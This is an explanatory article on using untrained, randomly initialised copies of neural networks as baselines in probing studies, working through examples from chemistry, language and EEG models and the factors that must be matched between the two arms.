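# Random-initialisation baselines in probing studies: how an untrained copy of a network shows what pre-training contributed

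## Probes, their scores and the untrained copy

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from a neural network's internal activations. Probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, so a high score alone doesn't show that training is responsible. To check, researchers use a random-initialisation baseline. They run the same probing procedure on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same architecture but random weights, and measure how far the score drops.

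The probe score hardly dropped in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025). The researchers examined SynFlowNet, a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is a neural network that builds an object step by step and is trained to produce a varied set of high-reward results. SynFlowNet builds molecules by applying documented chemical reactions to purchasable ingredients, and its reward is a standard index of drug-likeness. The researchers passed 32,054 molecules through the trained network and kept the 256 numbers that its final layer produced for each one. They then fitted linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from those numbers. On held-out molecules, the probes reached an R² of 0.586 for drug-likeness and 0.996 for molecular size, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the first version of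 the paper, from November 2025, the researchers had taken high scores from similar probes as a sign that the network encodes medicinal chemistry.

A revision in August 2026 added an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. With the same molecules and the same probes, it scored 0.581 on drug-likeness. Training added at most 0.036 on any of the eleven properties, and the untrained copy scored slightly higher on size and molecular weight. Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored at chance, so memorisation by the probe could not explain these scores.

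A S and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect the architecture and the way it takes in atoms. They withdrew the claim of learned chemistry, but did not conclude that training had achieved nothing. The trained network generates drug-like molecules that chemists could synthesise, and the untrained one cannot, so the trained network had learned something that these probes did not detect. All eleven properties they tested are fixed functions of the molecular graph, which the network receives as its input. Training taught the network which reaction to choose next, and no probe tested that.

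The control used only one random network, and the ±0.016 reported with the 0.581 measures variation between splits of the probe's data, not between networks. Using a single network probably doesn't matter for a difference of 0.005, but it gives only weak evidence either way about the 0.036 difference on molecular flexibility.

### Layers, weights and frozen networks

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines its entries using adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. The vector a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. The architecture is everything about the network except the values of the weights, including the number of layers, their widths and how they are connected.

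Language models need an extra component at the front, called the embedding layer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding layer, a table with one row of weights per token, then turns each token into a vector. Many papers also call representations from deeper in the network "embeddings", as A S and colleagues do with their 256 numbers. The difference between the table and these deeper vectors matters a good deal once a study trains the table.

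A new network starts with random weights. Training then changes them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Pre-training is any such training the network had before the probing study began. During the study, the network's weights stay frozen and only the probe's weights change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. If the network's weights changed too, the score would describe a network that had also been trained on the probing task.

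Probing became popular soon afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates probing's most productive years to 2016–2019, when researchers built up a large catalogue of information present in activations. The survey still advises thinking carefully about what to conclude from the presence of that information.

### From labelled inputs to a test score

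*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the standard experiments of that period. It tested what sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, retain about the sentence. One of its ten tasks was identifying the tense of the main verb.

The researchers first took sentences from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. They used 100,000 sentences to train the probe, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for the final test, with equal numbers of each label. They kept each main-verb form to a single set so that a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs.

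Next, the frozen encoder turns each sentence into a single vector h. The probe receives only these vectors and their labels, not the text. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights for each possible label, b is an offset, and softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. (Conneau and colleagues mostly used a slightly larger, nonlinear probe, but the steps are the same.) The validation set is used to choose settings such as the size of the probe or when to stop training. The score is the share of test sentences that the fitted probe labels correctly.

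A probe scored 89.5% on one encoder trained to translate English into French. That number alone doesn't show whether the score is high, a point Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes with an invented score of 87.8. In Belinkov's notation, a probing score depends on the probe, the probe's data, the network and the network's training data. Using an untrained copy of the network removes only the last of these.

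### The score and the gap

Write θ for the complete set of a network's frozen weights. Then S(θ) is the test performance of the best fitted probe on the representations that θ produces. "Best fitted" means that researchers fit a fresh probe for every θ. Carrying a probe over from the trained network to the untrained copy would make no sense, since the entries of the two networks' vectors have nothing to do with each other. The quantity of interest is

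gap = S(pre-trained) − mean of S(θ) over random draws of θ

In practice, researchers average the scores of a handful of untrained copies, because random networks differ somewhat from one another. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) made five untrained copies of each of seven pre-trained models for time series, such as sensor recordings. They averaged the copies' scores and subtracted the result from the pre-trained model's score. The gap averaged 2.58 percentage points of accuracy.

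Suppose a task has four equally common labels, so that guessing gets 25% right. A probe on the untrained copies averages 80%, and a probe on the pre-trained network gets 88%. This result can be reported as 63 points above chance or as 8 points above the untrained copies. The 63 points measure how well a probe can recover the property from the pre-trained network, compared with guessing. An engineer who wants a working detector needs this figure and need not care where the 63 points came from. The 8 points measure how much the score rises when trained weights replace random ones. Only these 8 points support the claim that pre-training taught the network the property, because a probe on the untrained copies already scores 55 points above chance.

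The same result is also a 40% cut in error. Out of 1,000 test inputs, the probe gets 200 wrong on the untrained copies and 120 wrong on the pre-trained network, which is 80 fewer errors. The percentage sounds far more impressive than 8 points, and it can be more informative when scores are near the top of the scale. But a rise from 98% to 98.8% is also a 40% cut, so it is best to print both raw scores and let readers calculate the percentage themselves. Using the percentage also means assuming that zero error is possible. Mistakes in the labels can make that impossible. When one of Conneau's co-authors checked 200 of the tense sentences by hand, the parser's label was right for only 85% of them.

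The two differences can also be much closer in size than in the invented example. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a language model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations at one of them, and trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%. The probe scored 99.1% on the trained model and 37.2% on the same model before its first training step. The trained model's score is therefore 88 points above chance and about 62 above the untrained model's. Pre-training clearly matters, but the untrained network already carries a usable trace of the added vector. Rubin and colleagues caution that a model that correctly reports the altered sentence may be using an easily available trace, with no general ability to inspect its own computation.

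### Four baselines

Papers use the word "baseline" for several different comparisons, and confusing them is an easy way to overstate a result.

- The chance baseline is the score that uniform guessing would get, which for accuracy is one divided by the number of labels.
- The majority-class baseline is the score from always giving the most common label. Only 92 of SynFlowNet's 32,054 molecules contain boron, so answering "no boron" every time would be 99.7% accurate.
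- The raw-input baseline is the score of a simple model that works on the input itself, or on a hand-made summary of it, with no network in between.
- The random-initialisation baseline is the score from running the full probing procedure on an untrained copy.

Conneau and colleagues reported versions of all but the first, which follows from the number of labels. Their tense task is useful to compare with their "word content" task, in which the probe must identify which one of 1,000 words a sentence contains.

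| Accuracy, % | Tense | Word content |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Majority class | 50.0 | 0.5 |
| Word statistics, no network | 77.7 | 97.8 |
| Average of the word embeddings | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Untrained encoder | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| Encoder trained on translation | 89.5 | 58.3 |
| Encoder trained to reproduce its input | 86.4 | 17.5 |

Against chance, the translation encoder looks very good at tense, at 39.5 points above guessing. Against its untrained copy it gains 0.3 points. In fact a plain average of the word embeddings, with no encoder at all, does almost as well as either. (The untrained encoder keeps those embeddings, which came from earlier training on text, so only part of it is random.)

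A probing study needs both a raw-input baseline and an untrained copy of the network. Random layers can make a property easier to read than it was in the input. Alain and Bengio found that, on images of handwritten digits, a linear probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. The raw-input baseline is still needed because it can outscore both the trained network and its untrained copy. On SynFlowNet's drug-likeness task, a linear model on standard chemical descriptors did so with a score of 0.612, although its lead disappeared when the test molecules had unfamiliar core structures.

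*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compares six pre-trained models of brain recordings with their untrained copies and with a raw-input baseline. The raw-input baseline is band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency bands. On sleep staging, five of the six pre-trained models beat band power, but three of those five scored lower than their untrained copies, so beating band power was not enough to show that pre-training helped.

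### When the trained network scores lower

The untrained copy's score is a reference level, not a minimum, because a trained network can score below it. The clearest example is in the word-content column, where training on translation lowered the score from 88.8% to 58.3%, a gap of minus 30.5 points. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim compared pre-trained and untrained scores for 183 pairs of model and dataset, and the pre-trained model scored lower in 53 of them.

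Training can produce a negative gap without erasing the property. The encoder in the last row of the table learned to compress a sentence into a vector from which a second network could reproduce the sentence. Such a vector has to contain information about the words, yet the probe picked the right word only 17.5% of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores the words in a complex form that their probe cannot easily read. That seems the most likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to positive gaps, because S(θ) measures how easily a particular kind of probe can extract a property, and training can make that easier or harder while the information stays in the network.

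## Why a probe can score well on an untrained network

An untrained network is still a fixed function of its input, so it always gives the same vectors for the same sentence and almost always gives different vectors for different sentences. A probe can learn labels from these vectors if the random layers leave the input in a form that the probe can use, as they often do in ordinary architectures.

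### Distinct inputs stay distinct

A probe cannot give two inputs different labels if the network gives them the same vector. Most current language models are transformers, which build a vector for each token by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of other tokens. Several components of a transformer can turn different vectors into the same one, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) lists normalisation and attention among them. But a language model receives only prompts, which are sequences of tokens from a fixed list. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a continuous space has plenty of room for each to have a different vector.

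Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that prompts do stay apart in decoder-only transformers, where each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final-layer representation of the last token of s when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two representations is

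h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every component of the network is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set that a random draw of θ has probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one θ that separates the prompts, for example by having an attention head copy the first token at which they differ into the last position. A randomly initialised transformer therefore gives the two prompts different representations with probability one.

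The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten the region onto the zero-volume set of weights where collisions happen. The proof needs smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

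Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in trained models and found no collisions, though some pairs came close. The nearest two representations were only 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.620 in the last layer. The theorem does not guarantee a minimum distance. A probe with a limited number of training examples also needs inputs with the same label to lie reasonably near one another, as well as distinct vectors for different inputs.

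### Random projections and nonlinear features

Random layers also tend to preserve distances. The simplest kind multiplies the input vector by a matrix of random numbers, an operation known as a random projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns any N points in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. It states that some linear map f into k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

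for every pair of points u and v, provided that k is at least 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). The usual proof draws f at random. For any one pair, the new squared distance is an average of k random terms, so it rarely strays far from the old one. With k this large, the chances of failure add up to less than one over all the pairs, so a suitable f must exist. A somewhat larger k makes a random draw almost certain to work.

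For 10,000 points and an error of at most 20% in squared distance, the formula requires about 2,100 dimensions, whether the original space had 5,000 or 5 million. Many layers are narrower than that. At 440 dimensions, the maximum error rises to about 50%, but well-separated classes can still remain distinguishable.

This explains why a random layer may do little harm, but not how it could help. It can help a linear probe only if it includes a nonlinear step, because a linear probe on a linear layer computes a linear function of the original input, and so can't draw any boundary that a linear probe on the input couldn't.

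In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how much extra dimensions help a linear classifier. Suppose that N points have no special alignments, and that the classifier has d adjustable numbers, including its offset. There are 2ᴺ ways to split the points into two classes, and the number that the classifier can produce is

C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of (N − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1]

That is all of them when N is at most d, exactly half when N = 2d, and a share close to zero when N is much larger.

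The four corners of a square, with coordinates 0 or 1, can be split into two classes in 16 ways. A line in the plane, which has d = 3, can produce all of these splits except the two that group opposite corners together. Suppose we add a third coordinate, z = max(0, x + y − 1). The function max(0, ·), or ReLU, is one of the most common nonlinear steps in neural networks. Here z is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the others, so the corners no longer lie in one plane. Since x + y − 2z is 0 at one pair of opposite corners and 1 at the other pair, a plane can now produce all 16 splits. Almost any random ReLU unit that is positive at some corners and zero at others would also work.

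Cover's count of the labellings a linear probe can fit includes meaningless ones, so it explains why a probe can fit its training examples but not why it does well on new ones. The expanded vectors must also keep similar inputs close together for the probe to generalise.

Alain and Bengio's early experiment on handwritten digits fits this account. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation and pooling step in an untrained network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Probe error fell most at the first ReLU, which is the first nonlinear step. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) traces the idea of getting answers from a random network to earlier work in reservoir computing, where engineers fixed a random network and trained only a classifier on its output. The engineers used this method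 for speech recognition and time-series prediction.

### Context without training

Labels often depend on neighbouring inputs, which even untrained layers combine. A convolution computes each output from a small window of adjacent inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector forward. The window and the reading order are the same whether the weights are random or trained.

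Leaving out normalisation, each block of a transformer computes

h = x + attention(x), then output = h + MLP(h)

where the MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. The added x and h are residual connections. Because of them, a token's final vector is the sum of its embedding and every later update, which gives the token's identity a direct route to the last layer. Attention adds a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, point out that the scores behind these weights are all close to zero at initialisation, so the weights are nearly equal. Each position therefore receives roughly a plain average of the tokens so far, after multiplication by random matrices. This is crude context, but a probe can use it.

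How much information a probe can use from an untrained network depends heavily on the architecture, as Conneau and colleagues found in 2018 with three untrained sentence encoders. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that here read the sentence in both directions. One used only the final state as its sentence vector, and the other took the maximum of each entry over all positions. The third encoder was convolutional. All three used trained word vectors. In the "swapped words" task, the probe must detect whether two adjacent words have changed places. In the "replaced word" task, it must detect whether a different noun or verb has replaced the original.

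| Accuracy, % | Sentence length | Word content | Swapped words | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 20.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Untrained LSTM, final state | 36.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.1 |
| Untrained LSTM, maximum | 73.3 | 88.8 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| Untrained convolutional encoder | 90.3 | 17.1 | 62.0 | 61.4 |

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it can't be used to detect whether two words have been swapped. An untrained LSTM that takes the maximum over its hidden states reaches 70.6% on this task, while one that keeps only its final state stays at chance. Conneau and colleagues suggest that multiplying word vectors by a random recurrent matrix marks their positions. That can't fully explain the results for detecting a replaced word, which may be anywhere in the sentence, but the untrained LSTM scored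 73.3% on that task, within 0.1 points of its translation-trained counterpart. On a sample that people had also judged, it labelled 83% of sentences as altered when only about half were. The researchers could find no clear reason for its choices.

### Tagging words from random vectors

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, determiner and so on. Suppose a probe is trained to do this directly from a random embedding table. Every occurrence of "love" has the same random vector, whose values are unrelated to parts of speech, but the probe can still learn which tag usually goes with that vector. If "love" is tagged as a noun 70 times and as a verb 30 times in the training data, the probe does best by always predicting "noun". On new text with the same proportions, it labels 70% of the occurrences of "love" correctly. No probe on this layer can do better,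 because the noun and verb uses have identical vectors. For a word like "the", which nearly always has the same tag, the probe is right nearly every time.

Zhang and Bowman measured this effect on about 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, labelled with 45 tags. Looking up each word's most common tag, without a network, gives 89.9% accuracy. Probes on two random embedding tables scored 90.2% and 90.1%. Probes one layer up, in untrained LSTMs, scored 93.7% and 93.8%, because the vector for "love" there also depends on whether "the" or "they" came before it. The best trained network reached 97.0%. Word memorisation can therefore account for about 90 of those 97 points and random context for nearly 4 more, which leaves a little over 3 for training.

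A probe must be large to memorise a whole vocabulary. By Cover's count, a linear probe on vectors of 500 numbers can reproduce arbitrary two-way labels for only about 1,000 words. Zhang and Bowman's vocabulary had 50,000 words, and their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which gave it more than half a million weights. A probe can still do well without learning the rare words, because common words make up most of any text.

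Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how well probes can memorise a tag for each word. In their control task, every word receives a random tag and keeps it throughout the text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word. They probed ELMo, a pre-trained LSTM language model. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 92.8%. On real parts of speech, the two probes scored 97.2% and 97.3%.

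Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained LSTM that used ELMo's trained word vectors. With linear probes, ELMo's part-of-speech accuracy was only 0.3 points higher (96.6% against 96.3%), but on the control task the untrained network scored 75.7% and ELMo only 65.2%. Word identity was therefore harder to read from ELMo, yet its tagging score was no lower. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on ELMo relied on something that training had produced. Similarly, Zhang and Bowman found that untrained LSTMs beat every trained network when probes had to name a neighbouring word. I think Hewitt and Liang's inference is sound for these LSTMs, but it doesn't carry over to every network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a part-of-speech control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one.

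A researcher can prevent word memorisation from helping a probe by keeping the training words out of the test set, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does for probes of character counts. A random vector for an unseen word carries no information about its label. The probe may still score well in other ways. Conneau and colleagues took this precaution with the main verbs in their tense task, and their untrained encoder still scored 89.2%. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs were good predictors of the label. The encoder also used trained word vectors, which already carried information about tense.

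### Biases in random transformers

Untrained transformers also have biases. Li and colleagues gave random token sequences to randomly initialised transformers and recorded which token each network ranked as most likely to come next. With about 50,000 possible tokens, an unbiased network would rarely rank any particular token first. A GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token first for 10.2% of sequences of 1,024 tokens. With another random seed, a different token ranked first most often, for 6.35% of sequences. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style network, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of sequences.

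Li and colleagues trace the bias to a contraction, in which the vectors for different inputs turn towards a common direction. They measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its outputs always have a positive part in common. For two independent random inputs, one simplified layer with ReLU raises the expected similarity from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the similarity stays at 0. Attention then strengthens the contraction. Averaging T vectors keeps the part that they share and cancels much of the rest, which brings the similarity to

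T / (T + π − 1)

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. In a complete 12-layer network, where residual connections preserve more of the differences between inputs, the average similarity was 0.46.

Contraction shrinks the differences between inputs without removing them, and a probe's offset can cancel a constant shift. Small differences may still be harder to learn from a limited training set. This could be one reason words are harder to memorise on some random models, although nobody tested it in these studies. A probe's score on an untrained transformer also depends partly on the transformer's own biases, which vary with the architecture and the seed.

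### Why the presence of information cannot separate the arms

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a general conclusion about what probes can show. Let S be a sentence and T a label, such as the part of speech of one of its words. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. If R is a representation, then H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known, and the mutual information is the difference between them:

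I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Applying a function f to a sentence S can lose information about its label T but can't add any. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S), where I is mutual information. A network's representation of a sentence is a function of that sentence, so pre-training can't give the representation more information about the label than the sentence contains.

If the network also gives distinct sentences distinct representations, then f has an inverse, and a second use of the inequality gives

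I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S)

All the terms must be equal, so the representation holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a pre-trained transformer. They assumed that it gives different sentences different representations, because two vectors in a continuous space almost never coincide. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a corresponding result for decoder-only transformers, which don't include BERT.

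If a pre-trained network and its untrained copy both keep distinct inputs distinct, they hold the same information about every label. The gap between them, measured in bits, would be zero no matter what pre-training had done. Nikolaou and colleagues regard their theorem as good news for probing, since a probe that fails can't have failed because the information was missing. But the information was also there before training, so finding it afterwards is no evidence that training put it there.

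Real probes do find gaps between representations, because they have limited capacity and limited data. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced it to 0.64 bits using only the word's identity, 0.39 using fastText vectors (trained word vectors that ignore context) and 0.23 using BERT. In Basque, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText (0.36 bits against 0.29). A perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, since BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Their figures therefore reflect how much information a probe extracted, which can be much less than the representation contains.

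Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it easy to use with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the danger quickly only from the photograph. There is a similar contrast between a linear probe and an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover prompts. Given one layer's vectors for every position, the algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from the language model GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It uses the network's weights to test candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, whereas a linear probe can only multiply a vector by a matrix and add an offset.

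Even when the pre-trained and untrained networks must contain the same information, it can therefore be easier to extract from one than from the other. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers who prefer simple probes have had ease of extraction in mind, but argue that it needs a rigorous definition. One candidate is codelength, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses to capture both the effort of extraction and the final accuracy.

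A stronger probe can shrink the measured difference between a pre-trained network and an untrained copy. In one of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. ELMo's first layer beat the untrained LSTM by 9.8 points with a simple probe, but by 6.0 points with a probe that had a hidden layer. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, for the different purpose of estimating information.

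## What must be equal in the two arms

The gap between the pre-trained and untrained networks' probe scores measures the effect of pre-training only if nothing else differs between the two arms. The probe is the hardest part to keep equal because its strength depends partly on the vectors it receives.

### Comparators of a different width

Many studies compare a pre-trained network with a weaker baseline than an untrained copy. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, through its pre-training. For comparison, they fitted linear classifiers to random word vectors and to GloVe vectors, which ignore context. RoBERTa's representations have 768 entries, while standard GloVe vectors have at most 300.

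For each label, a linear probe has one weight per entry of the vector, plus an offset. With the 17 part-of-speech tags of the Universal Dependencies scheme, that makes

17 × (300 + 1) = 5,117 parameters at width 300

17 × (768 + 1) = 13,073 parameters at width 768

By Cover's count, a linear probe on 300-dimensional word vectors can produce half of all two-way splits of 602 examples, while one on a network's 768-dimensional vectors can do the same for 1,538. If the network scores five points higher than the word vectors, some of the difference may come from the larger probe, some from context that even random layers would mix in, and some from pre-training. We can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

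Width affects scores in practice too. *No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders at seven widths, from 512 to 24,576, and reports that wider encoders mostly scored higher. Researchers can equalise widths with a random projection. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) describes projecting image features down to chosen widths between 2 and 1,280 and fitting the same probe at each.

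The two arms must have the same architecture as well as the same width. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT with random vectors of 768 entries, using the same labels and probe settings. Those vectors carry no information about the text, so the comparison shows only that the probe can't reach the score it gets on BERT from noise. An untrained BERT would give the probe information about word identity and some crude context.

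Liu and colleagues used a better comparator, RoBERTa at initialisation. In a pilot experiment, probes with hidden layers scored far higher on it than linear probes did, sometimes coming close to the highest scores of all. They therefore used linear probes.

### A matching checklist

A true untrained copy has the right architecture and width automatically. Researchers have to keep the rest equal themselves.

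| What must match | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A comparator with no layers that combine tokens makes pre-training look better, because the gap then includes what random layers add. |
| Width | The wider arm gets a larger probe and usually a higher score. |
| Layer | Scores change with depth even in untrained networks, so the gap mixes depth with training. |
| Pooling (how several vectors become one) | The bias can be huge in either direction. On word content, Conneau's untrained LSTM scored about twice as high with the maximum as with the final state. |
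| Tokeniser | The arms receive different sequences, and one may split a word into more pieces than the other. |
| Labelled data | More training examples or an easier test set raise one arm's score. |
| Trainable parameters | An extra trained part can learn some of the task itself, which favours the arm that has it. |
| Regularisation (a penalty on large probe weights) | A weaker penalty lets one probe fit more closely, which can help or cause overfitting. |
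| Learning-rate search | The arm with more settings to try has more chances of a good fit, or a lucky one. |
| Stopping rule | Stopping early holds back the arm whose probe learns more slowly. |
| Layer-selection rule | Picking the best layer by test score inflates that arm's result, by 0.034 on average in the EEG study by Jeon and colleagues. |

Software defaults can make the two arms unequal without anyone noticing. Dani and Liebe reported that a short extra round of training without labels greatly improved seizure detection from brain recordings. For BIOT, one of their pre-trained models, the gain was 36.2 points of ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the probe rates a random seizure recording above a random seizure-free one, so guessing scores 50. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal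 (2026) examined the released code. By default, it probed the pre-trained network in one arm but started the extra training from random weights in the other. When both arms started from the pre-trained weights, the gain for BIOT was −0.6 points. Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings had produced the published figures.

### Equal parameter counts, unequal capacity

Two probes with the same number of parameters can differ in how much they can fit in practice. *No Training Required* randomly projected the outputs of two trained encoders up to 24,576 dimensions to match those of the random encoders. If the projection is linear, as random projections usually are, it gives a linear probe several times as many parameters but no new decision boundaries.

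The arrangement of the parameters matters as well. *Backbone-Informed Adaptation after EEG Pretraining* (2026) compares two small trainable modules placed between a frozen network and its classifier. The first has 85,810 parameters and combines information across electrodes and time, and the second has 86,014 and processes each vector separately. The first scored 3.4 points lower on emotion recognition and 3.4 points higher on sleep staging. Its lead on sleep staging fell to 0.2 points when the researchers also trained a later component that reads sequences of recordings. They trained both modules with the same recipe, so some of the differences may come from how well it suited each one.

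An untrained copy has the same parameter count and arrangement as the pre-trained network, but its vectors differ. If they are c times as large as the pre-trained network's and equally informative, a probe can make the same predictions with weights 1/c as large. The usual penalty, λ‖w‖², is then 1/c² as large, so the same λ restrains the untrained arm's probe less. Johny and Sankoorikal found that BIOT's random features were 3.5 to 11 times larger than its pre-trained ones. At those sizes, the penalty from a shared λ would be about 12 to 121 times smaller in the untrained arm.

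Scale affects the effective learning rate in a similar way. In plain gradient descent, vectors c times larger produce weight changes about c times larger, and the new weights then multiply those larger vectors, so one step moves the probe's output about c² times as far. The Adam optimiser largely corrects for the size of the gradient, which leaves a factor of about c. With a fixed number of steps, the probe on the larger vectors usually gets further in training.

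Even vectors of the same overall size can give a probe different effective capacity. For a linear probe fitted by least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖², a standard measure is

effective parameters = the sum of sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ) over all directions i

where sᵢ² is the total squared variation of the training vectors along direction i. Take two arms with ten directions each, a total variation of 100 and λ = 1. If every direction has a variation of 10, the probe has 9.1 effective parameters. If one direction has 99.1 and the other nine have 0.1 each, it has 1.8. The second arm has a low effective rank, which means that a few directions hold nearly all the variation. A property stored along a weak direction is then hard to read, because the probe needs large weights to use it and the penalty discourages them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes the same cost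 for low-variance encodings.

Weak directions also slow the fitting down, because gradient descent needs more steps when the condition number, the ratio of the largest sᵢ to the smallest, is high. For a layer's weight matrix, the condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any vector. Johny and Sankoorikal measured a condition number of 8 million in the last layer of CBraMod, another pre-trained EEG model, which means the layer squeezes some directions almost to nothing. That layer reconstructs the input signal, and the released code probed its output.

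The code also left dropout on, so the network randomly set some activations to zero during probing. This noise was 2.3 to 2.8 times as large as the variation between inputs in the pre-trained network and 1.1 times as large in an untrained one, so dropout harmed the pre-trained arm more. With the released code and its multilayer probe, the untrained copy scored 89.5 and the pre-trained network 84.2. When Johny and Sankoorikal fitted a linear probe to the preceding layer with dropout off, the pre-trained network led by 6.4 points.

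### Standardising and tuning each arm

The simplest remedy for differences in scale is to standardise the activations. Researchers subtract the mean of each vector entry and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from that arm's own training examples. Jeon and colleagues did this in both arms before fitting a logistic regression. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) instead uses layer normalisation without trainable parameters, which rescales each vector as a whole.

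Standardising does not remove the correlations between entries, so effective rank and conditioning can still differ between the arms. Researchers therefore also need to tune the probe separately in each arm. They try the same list of learning rates and penalties in both, and use validation data to choose the best setting for each. The chosen settings may differ, but both arms get the same search budget.

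Tuning the probe greatly changed the result in Johny and Sankoorikal's study. Their fixed recipe used one learning rate and 10 passes through the training data. With it, the pre-trained BIOT scored 55.0 on Dani and Liebe's test set, 35.1 points below the untrained one's 90.1. Johny and Sankoorikal then tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty in each arm, with up to 500 passes and early stopping on validation data. The gap shrank to 12.2 points, so about two-thirds of it had come from how they trained the probe. The rest may have more to do with the test set, which contained only two patients. When they averaged over five other groupings of patients, the pre-trained network scored 2.0 points lower than the untrained one, even with the fixed recipe.

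Across 16 comparisons of pre-trained and untrained features, tuning the probe changed which features scored higher seven times for BIOT and never for CBraMod. In six of those seven cases, the gap before tuning was at most 2.2 points, so a small gap measured with an untuned probe is unreliable.

The fixed recipe held back the pre-trained BIOT, but a shared setting can also hurt the untrained arm. When Jeon and colleagues trained whole networks instead of just probes, they gave the untrained copies ten times the learning rate of the pre-trained ones, because a shared rate would have under-trained them.

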